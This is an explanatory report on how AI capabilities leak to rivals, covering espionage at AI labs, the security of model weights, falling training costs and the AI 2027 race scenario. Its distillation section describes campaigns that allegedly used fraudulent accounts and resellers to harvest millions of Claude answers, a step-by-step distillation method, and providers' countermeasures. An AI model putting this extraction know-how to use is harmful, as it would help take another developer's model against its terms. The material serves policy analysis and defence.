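The courts have been less willing to hold a company responsible for what its new employees know. In August 2025 Musk's xAI sued a former researcher, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI. A month later xAI also sued OpenAI, pointing to eight employees who had moved there at about the same time.

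Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had made no allegations "about the conduct of OpenAI itself", according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). xAI filed a new version, which she dismissed in June without allowing another. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a new recruit about past work is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft.

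Sarah Tishler, a litigator at Beck Reed Riden, told Ars Technica that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. Downloaded files alone would not be enough. This is hard to prove because a former employer can rarely see inside a rival's lab. The law therefore does little to slow the spread of methods that people carry in their heads from one company to another.

### Intruders, listening devices and false applicants

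In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024.

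In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a company conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "no indications" that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not explain what he meant to do with the recordings. Bhutia's *Espionage Comes For AI* suggests this may be the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI company, but no court has yet tried the charge. If the charge is true, the case fits the RAND workshop's warning about overheard conversations.

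The following month prosecutors accused a Russian man of watching a defence technology company's employees for Moscow. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company is probably Palantir, which makes data-analysis software.

Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times report on how the companies are responding. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and closed-off areas in its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Before it sold shares in November, Anthropic warned investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do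 so.

### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights

The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case up to December 2025, and none of the 2026 cases described here involved weights. LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta had sent them to outside researchers, and in January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked an older model that Mistral had shared. Neither was a frontier model, and both leaked without a break-in at the developer.

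This record is weaker evidence than it looks. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A victim who does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about its much smaller loss. A state that had stolen a model could also run it in secret. But weights are harder to steal than ideas because they are so large. If a company limited the data leaving its servers to one megabyte a second, a thief could copy 2,000 pages of text in seconds, but copying a 1.4-terabyte model, the size of a compressed Kimi K3, would take 16 days, and someone might notice in that time.

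### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of security. A system at a given level would probably stop a certain kind of attacker and any weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
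| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals a leading American model, which is the kind of operation that levels 4 and 5 are meant to protect against.

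The companies seldom describe their own security in these terms. When Anthropic introduced a stricter standard in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The standard was meant to stop most attackers, but not the most sophisticated states or insiders, so it fell short of level 4. Google DeepMind does use RAND's scale. Its 2025 safety framework recommended about level 2 for models that could seriously help someone carry out a cyberattack, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These levels were goals and do not show what security Google had achieved.

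In November 2026 Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets its staff, restricts access and monitors insiders. Level 3 and above require measures like these, but an outsider can't tell from a list of measures which attackers they would stop. OpenAI was vaguer, saying that it took the protection of its technology seriously.

Any security level reached in 2024 or 2025 may also give less protection now. RAND measured attackers by people, time and money, and AI lets attackers do more with the same amount of each. Ten criminals with a model as good at finding flaws as Claude Mythos might carry out attacks that once required a state agency. Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first, which is one reason Anthropic and others gave defenders early access.

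### What tight security costs

Security slows research if people have to ask permission to see each other's work. Los Alamos had to choose between secrecy and speed in 1943. The army wanted each group of scientists to know only what its own task required, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on open discussion within the laboratory because the problems were connected. The bomb was ready in little more than two years, but the spies Fuchs and Hall could tell Moscow far more than they needed to know for their own jobs.

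Whether strict security is worth the delay depends partly on the size of a company's lead. Suppose it slows research by 10%, or 1.2 months over a year. If a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead, the security must lower the yearly chance of theft by at least 15 percentage points to be worth the delay. With a three-month lead, it must lower the chance by 40 points. A company just ahead of its rivals therefore has little reason to slow down for secrecy, even though a stolen model may be most dangerous in a close race.

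This calculation covers only the company's place in the race, not the harm that a thief could do to everyone else with a capable model and no safeguards. That harm gives governments a reason to demand more security than a company would choose. Some precautions also hardly slow research. An automatic check for source maps before each release would have prevented the Claude Code leak.

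## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Any customer can collect a closed model's answers, while getting its weights requires breaking into the developer's servers. Anthropic accuses four Chinese companies of collecting about 45 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation, and US agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Several researchers think this exaggerates the effect of distillation, and nobody has measured how much it shortens the lag.

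### How one model learns from another

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The procedure has four steps:

1. The student's developers choose prompts in the area they want to improve, such as programming tasks.
2. They send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers, along with its reasoning if they can see it.
3. They throw out bad answers, for instance by running the code or having another model grade it.
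4. They train the student to predict the saved answers one word at a time, adjusting its weights so that the teacher's next word becomes more likely.

The developers do not need the teacher's code or weights, because each answer is a worked example of the skill they want. The teacher's developer may have spent a fortune finding out how to produce such answers, but the student only has to imitate them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that Chinese teams pay for a difficult answer once and can then train on it repeatedly (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

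Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and one of them describes a typical small project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. They published their work in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released the preview of o1.

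In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student model learns the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word, not just the word the teacher chose. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that companies selling access to a model do not reveal enough information for this, so their rivals have to work with the text alone.

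### What the student still needs

Distillation works well only if the student model is already capable. DeepSeek showed this when it trained several smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1, its reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares these models' scores on the AIME mathematics exam and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

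| Model | Weights used for each word | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

None of the student models matched R1, even though they were all trained on the same examples. The smallest scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. Test scores can also overstate a distilled model's general ability, because its developers choose training examples that resemble the tests.

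A student model occasionally outperforms its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Interconnects attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. But a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Researchers have often found that training on a particular model's answers made their own model worse, for reasons they could not predict.

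Distillation also covers only part of the training. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* places the main use of distillation in an early stage that gives a model its first examples of how to reason. Developers then apply reinforcement learning to the model's own attempts, as DeepSeek did with R1. Another model's answers cannot replace those attempts, so the follower still needs many chips and good practice problems.

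### Anthropic's figures

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, compiles the figures.

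| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid topics censored in China |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Coding agents and their use of tools |
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

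The Alibaba exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June 2026, an average of about 640,000 a day.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies bought access through resellers, who spread the requests over many false accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' requests. It traced the requests partly through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

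Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A follower that distils can therefore start learning from a new model almost as soon as its developer releases it.

SCSP cautions that these are one company's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported limits on selling them chips. But its figures leave out anything it failed to detect and any use of other American models.

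### The accusations about R1

The best-known accusation concerns DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI at first said that DeepSeek might have trained on answers from OpenAI's models. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives accusing DeepSeek of stealing its intellectual property through large-scale distillation, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

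DeepSeek published its work on R1 in the journal Nature in September 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which may have included text generated by OpenAI's models.

US security agencies sided with OpenAI in September 2026. But the American models they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out more than six months after R1. DeepSeek may have used those two models for later updates, but it could not have used them to catch up with o1.

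### What the US government alleges

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have collected billions of words or parts of words from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

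The agencies base this judgement on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those are good evidence that the companies wanted the data, but they don't show how much of the finished models' ability came from it. The agencies also say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they give no figure for either.

One of their more specific claims is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot had little time, because the government ordered Fable 5 withdrawn in June and it was on sale for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have added some data at the last stage, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

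The House Select Committee on the CCP and the House Homeland Security Committee made a similar accusation on 20 November in their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). After spending seven months investigating why American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models, they concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. The Homeland Security Committee lists the September advisory among its sources, so the report is not independent of it. The committees also received classified briefings, which outsiders cannot assess.

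The Reuters review, which draws on Chinese organisations' own accounts of their work, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. For example, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

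### China's reply, and the charge of hypocrisy

China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusations on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said they lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after the American ones for copying to explain them. That argument is weak if MiniMax really switched to a new model within a day.

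After the September advisory, the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* reported. Chinese officials were slightly more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they told American officials that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific.

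The charge of a double standard has some truth to it. The American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. American developers have also trained on other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

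Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, goes further and argues that Western companies also distil, but from people, by paying experts in fields such as medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies then get similar material more cheaply from the resulting models. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' answers.

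These cases differ in whether the source agreed. The experts were paid volunteers, and Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 for others to use. OpenAI and Anthropic, with some exceptions, forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers. A student model learns just as much from answers that its developer obtained by breaking a contract, so permission matters only to whether distillation is fair.

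### Whether the volumes could explain the results

Interconnects converts Anthropic's February figures into amounts of training data. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, with MiniMax collecting most of that. That much data could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were enough for little more than an experiment, and Lambert expected them to make a negligible difference to its next model. Even so, he doubted that distillation was crucial to any of the three companies.

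A relatively small number of tokens can have a large effect, however, as did the examples that DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models, which came to only about 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek's requests to Claude would have come to 1.5 to 4 billion tokens at the same rate, though it used some of those requests for grading and for politically sensitive questions.

Beren thinks reinforcement learning produces the large gains in ability, and that distilled examples, whatever their volume, mainly save time at the start. DeepSeek had already trained a version of R1 without them. If Chinese companies lost access to American models, they could hire their own experts. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* similarly predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt small independent companies more than giants such as ByteDance, which have large stores of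 their own data.

Lambert thinks the effect of distillation is shrinking, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Distillation remains most useful when a company enters a field where the leaders are far ahead, such as advanced physics.

### No measurement of the time saved

Nobody has published a measurement of how many months distillation takes off the lag. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one of several factors, but none of them gave a number.

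By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index of many tests, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. The gap therefore grew in 2025, when the alleged campaigns were under way. But the lag doesn't show how much the campaigns helped, because it might have grown more without them and test scores can't separate what a company copied from what it worked out itself.

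The closest thing to a measurement of how much distillation helps is Epoch AI's estimate of how much less computing power the distilled Qwen models needed in training to reach a given score. The saving was several-fold on GPQA and far larger on a mathematics test, so it depends heavily on the skill. For a broad range of skills, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation could shrink a tenfold disadvantage in computing power by a factor of several, but not eliminate it.

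Suppose distillation lets a follower match a model with a third of the compute it would otherwise need. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year and the follower's own compute stays the same, distillation saves it a year. If its compute also grows fivefold a year, the saving is ln 3 / ln 15 years, or about five months. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models in 2026 at four months, so under the second scenario the lag would have been about twice as long without distillation. This rough estimate depends on the guess that distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, and the saving would be much smaller if Beren is right that companies could replace the data.

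Distillation helps a company come close to matching an existing model, but to overtake the leader, the company needs discoveries of its own. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

### Countermeasures

The simplest defence is to hide the model's reasoning, which is the most valuable part of an answer for training. OpenAI did this with o1, and Google did the same with Gemini after first showing the reasoning to users. Google's change also affected academics, some of whom had built their research on that reasoning. Hiding the reasoning is an imperfect defence, because a customer can still ask the model to explain its answer step by step. In October 2026, Anthropic added further protections for Claude's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight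 Models*).

The security agencies also recommend that companies subtly change their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. However, a company could mistake an ordinary customer for a distiller and give them worse answers without telling them.

A company could prevent distillation almost entirely by not selling access to its best model, or by offering it only inside its own products. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling model access to programmers, because too much of its business depends on those sales. Rivals could start collecting a first AGI's answers the day it went on sale, but they would have none to learn from if its developer kept it in-house.

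No single company sees all of a campaign that uses several American models, so Anthropic shares warning signs with other developers and cloud providers. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would allow more of this sharing. *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Rep. George Whitesides's office, says the bill would let AI companies exchange information about threats and coordinate their responses.

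The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of the companies behind them, and would allow sanctions against those companies, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the act's aim because existing laws on hacking and trade secrets are probably too weak, but recommends changes so that the law does not discourage legitimate research. Hansen (2026) argues in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that the act would give American developers more time to make their models safe. How much time it would give them depends on how much distillation helps their competitors, which nobody has measured.

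The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on 22 April 2026, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Congress had not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen was urging lawmakers to do so. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

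## GPT-2 and the falling cost of building a given model

A developer who cannot get the leader's code, weights or answers can still wait until the same capability is cheap enough to build. Training OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and by March 2026 anyone could train an equally good model for about $40. If the cost of an AGI fell at the same rate, a developer with a hundredth of the first builder's budget could afford one after about five years. The wait would be shorter if costs fell faster for large models than for small ones, and much longer if the leaders kept their methods secret.

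### From $43,000 to $40

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights and was trained for a week on 32 Google chips, which rented for $8 an hour each. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes how Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, beat GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models. In January 2026 his model trained in 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. At $24 an hour for all eight, that cost $73, nearly 600 times less than in 2019. The cost had therefore fallen about 2.5-fold a year.

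Karpathy then opened a public contest to beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests in the shortest time. The costs below assume the same $24 an hour.

| Date in 2026 | Training time | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 hours | $73 | First record |
| 2 February | 2.91 hours | $70 | Less precise arithmetic, which is faster |
| 5 February | 2.76 hours | $66 | More text in each training step |
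| 3 March | 2.02 hours | $48 | A better collection of text |
| 9 March | 1.80 hours | $43 | Improvements that an AI agent found |
| 14 March | 1.65 hours | $40 | More improvements from an AI agent |

Nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists the first five records, and programmerraja's guide to the code, *Nanochat*, lists the sixth. The AI agent experimented without human help for about two days on a model with half as many layers, which trained in five minutes. The agent's improvements also worked on the full-sized model.

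Some of these models only just match GPT-2. Karpathy trained the 3 March version seven times, and three of those runs scored below GPT-2, although the average was slightly above it.

All the figures, including the $43,000, are for a single successful training run. They leave out salaries and failed experiments, of which there can be many. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas in a similar contest. Most made the model worse. The one that worked changed about 15 lines of code and saved 0.6 seconds. A follower who uses a published recipe avoids the cost of this search.

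### Cheaper chips and better methods

Karpathy credits better chips, software, methods and data for the fall in cost. To separate these effects, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach 2026) compared the original GPT-2 with a copy that Karpathy had trained earlier, in 2024, for $672.

By their advertised speeds, the chips of 2024 could do about ten times as much calculation per dollar as those of 2019. Karpathy also needed only about a third as much calculation as OpenAI, because he used better-filtered text and did not repeat it, while OpenAI had probably gone through the same text about ten times. Dividing $50,000, the upper estimate of GPT-2's original cost, by ten and then by three gives about $1,700, which is still more than twice what Karpathy paid. Gundlach attributes the remaining difference mainly to software that used more of the chips' capacity, but warns that some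 of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

Between 2024 and January 2026 the cost fell another ninefold, while the price of renting an H100 only fell from about $3.44 to $3 an hour, so nearly all of the drop must have come from methods, data and software. Over the full seven years, chips account for roughly a tenfold fall, or about 1.4-fold a year, and everything else accounts for a 50- to 60-fold fall, or about 1.8-fold a year.

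The contest that the Yale students entered makes improvements in method easier to see, because everyone uses the same eight chips and the same text. Entrants race to train the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds. The students' record in May then cut it to 81.2 seconds.

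A 31-fold gain in under two years is much faster than GPT-2's long-run trend, but a lot of it came from adopting existing techniques. METR found that the first 20 records mostly applied techniques that researchers elsewhere already used. Gundlach estimates that since 2019, better methods have reduced the computation needed for a model of this size by only 1.6-fold a year, or 2.2-fold with better data.

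Some of the contest's tricks also work only on small models. Karpathy found, for example, that a larger model needed twice as much text per training step as a small one. Frontier developers have adopted other ideas from the contest. Moonshot used Muon, a method of adjusting weights that a contestant invented, to train Kimi K2, and Z.ai used it to train GLM-4.5.

### More builders, but better models for the richest

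Falling costs help the leader too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects:

- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model over time.

They express performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) calculations at current chip prices, and current methods (*f*ₐ) turn those into performance. Better chips and better methods both raise *p* for every developer, whatever their budget.

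Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual all want to build a model with some new ability, but none of them can afford it yet. As costs fall, the large company builds it first, then the smaller company, and finally the individual. By then the large company can build a much better model, so it also discovers the next abilities first, including any dangerous ones.

The leader loses this advantage if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve them. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) predicts something similar for AI in general. Each extra dollar spent on training improves a model less than the last, so "meek" models, those trained with modest resources, should approach the performance of the best ones.

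According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whether they do depends on how one measures ability. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially. But the gap never closes on many measures without a limit, such as the length of task that a model can complete.

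Both can be true of the same models. Suppose a single wrong step ruins a task, and the leader's model gets 0.1% of steps wrong while the follower's gets 0.2% wrong. Later, both models make a tenth as many errors.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 100-step task, at first | 90% | 82% |
| Success on a 100-step task, later | 99% | 98% |
| Longest task with a 50% chance of success, at first | 693 steps | 346 steps |
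| Longest task with a 50% chance of success, later | 6,931 steps | 3,465 steps |

The follower has nearly caught up on the 100-step task, but the gap in task length has grown tenfold.

Both kinds of measure matter for AGI. If any AI above a certain level of capability can help someone make a biological weapon, a follower's system above that level is dangerous even if the leader's is far better. In a direct contest, such as cyberattack against defence, the better system may win every time. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to protect everyone else from weaker ones. They doubt this would work in biology, where a better model might not find a cure for what a slightly worse one had designed.

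### How long a smaller developer would have to wait

The formula for a follower with less compute than the leader also works for one with less money. If the first AGI costs *C* to build and the cost falls by a factor *r* each year, a developer with a budget of *B* can afford it after *t* years, where

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*).

The table shows the wait in years if the first AGI costs $10 billion.

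| Follower's budget | 2.5-fold a year | Fourfold a year | Thirteenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| $100 million | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| $10 million | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| $1 million | 10.1 | 6.6 | 3.6 |

A growing budget shortens the wait. If costs fall fourfold a year and a developer with $100 million doubles its budget every year, it waits 2.2 years instead of 3.3.

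Epoch AI estimated the thirteenfold rate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). It is the yearly fall in what users pay to reach a given benchmark score with existing models, not in what developers pay to train a model. The rate varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year for two mathematics tests. These rates help predict how soon many people could use an AGI that someone sells, but they are little help in predicting how soon others could build their own.

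The best recent figure for training is GPT-2's 2.5-fold fall a year, because it compares the actual cost of two complete runs, though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. The fourfold rate comes from studies that include larger models. RAND reported that better methods halved the compute language models needed about every eight months, and Pilz and colleagues say that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. Together these cut the cost by a factor of 2.8 × 1.4, or about four, each year. But the data on methods end in 2023, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the estimate of how fast methods improve is biased. At these two rates, a reasonable starting point is that a developer with a hundredth of the budget would wait roughly three to five years, provided it can get the methods and the chips.

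### When very many people could build an AGI

The formula gives the wait for one developer. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, asked what would happen if a very large number of people could build an unsafe AGI before anyone could build a safe one. Asya Bergal wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It gives no number of years, but lists conditions that would make this outcome likely:

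- A safe AGI is much harder to build than an unsafe one.
- Progress depends on software more than on compute.
- The compute available to individuals grows quickly, and an unsafe AGI needs only a simple extension of existing techniques.
- Organisations cannot keep their software secret for long.

Bergal was extrapolating from machine learning in 2020, when small teams often reproduced large organisations' results with far fewer resources. Bergal also expected companies to stay fairly open, because secrecy makes it harder to recruit researchers.

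A reader replied to Bergal that a few people will be able to build an AGI before many can, and one of those few probably will. After that, things would quickly get much better or much worse, so the world might never reach the stage Bergal described. Another reader answered that most of those able to build an unsafe AGI might choose not to, because of laws or fear of the consequences. If each had only a 1% chance of going ahead, it would take about 100 of them before one was likely to (the chance is 63% if they decide independently). A third reader doubted the 1% figure after talking to two people who considered building AGI an important goal, one of whom had spoken of being prepared to "walk over bodies" to do it.

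A commenter also suggested that the cost might fall faster if the first AGI relied on a new algorithm. Others might then need far less compute within a year, since nobody would yet have found the obvious shortcuts. If it relied on a familiar algorithm running on the world's largest computer, the same drop might take a couple of years. Later cases partly support this distinction. Within days of DeepSeek publishing R1, others repeated its new training method on a small scale for as little as $30, while GPT-2's cost fell steadily over seven years.

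Bergal's condition about secrecy has held up fairly well, judging by how quickly rivals matched o1, but the condition about compute has not. Individuals can now build a GPT-2, but by mid-2025 only a dozen developers had trained a model with roughly GPT-4's compute. Cheap projects such as Alpaca started from weights a large company had already trained.

### What could keep smaller developers out

The most advanced models are getting more expensive to build, even as the cost of building a given model falls. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year. Some of that pays for serving customers, so training costs may be growing at a different rate. But if the cost of the most advanced model rose fourfold a year,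 each year before the first AGI would make that AGI four times as expensive to build. With the cost of building it then falling fourfold a year, each of those years would add a year to a follower's wait.

The machines are also a barrier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. A follower could rent part of one for a few months, but only if the owner had spare capacity and was willing to let a competitor use it.

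*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the savings from better methods grow with the amount of compute used, so large developers have gained more from these methods than small ones. The best examples are the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text.

Gundlach estimates that for small models, trained with about 10¹⁸ calculations, better methods cut the compute needed 155-fold between 2012 and 2023. The usual estimate for language models over the same period is 22,000-fold. A follower trying to build an AGI with a much smaller computer might therefore benefit much less from the leader's methods than the leader did, and wait longer than the fourfold rate implies.

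The formula assumes that followers learn every improvement at once, but developers can keep their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and staff who change employers.

Secrecy could make the wait much longer. At the fourfold rate, a developer with a hundredth of the first builder's budget waits 3.3 years. If it got better methods at half the speed, so that its compute needs halved every 16 months instead of every eight, it would wait 5.3 years. If it got no better methods and benefited only from cheaper chips, it would wait more than 13 years. That last case is unlikely, since followers also make their own discoveries. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that as long as some progress is shared, secrecy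 delays followers but doesn't change the long-run result on measures that have an upper limit.

Chips are concentrated in few hands, so a follower with enough money may still be unable to buy them, much as countries that wanted nuclear weapons struggled to get fissile material. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

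If a Chinese developer had only that one site, and better methods halved its compute needs every eight months, the developer would need about two and a half years to match a model trained on all of Colossus 2. The measured lag of the best Chinese models is shorter, at three to eight months, partly because companies do not devote an entire site of that size to training one model. Chinese developers can also use other data centres, train for longer and learn from American models. A shortage of chips may hold them back more if the first AGI needs most of the world's largest data centre.

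Fogelson and colleagues think export controls on chips can permanently preserve a lead only in abilities that have no upper limit. If the goal is to pass a fixed threshold, the controls only delay followers, because better methods and chips keep reducing the amount of hardware needed.

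## AI 2027 and whether automated research lets the leader pull away

Better methods and cheaper chips let followers catch up unless the leader speeds up even more. Automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could give the leader that extra speed. It would also make the same lag matter more. Today, a company four months behind sells a somewhat worse product. If research ran ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

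### The race in AI 2027

The best-known account of how this might happen is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind.

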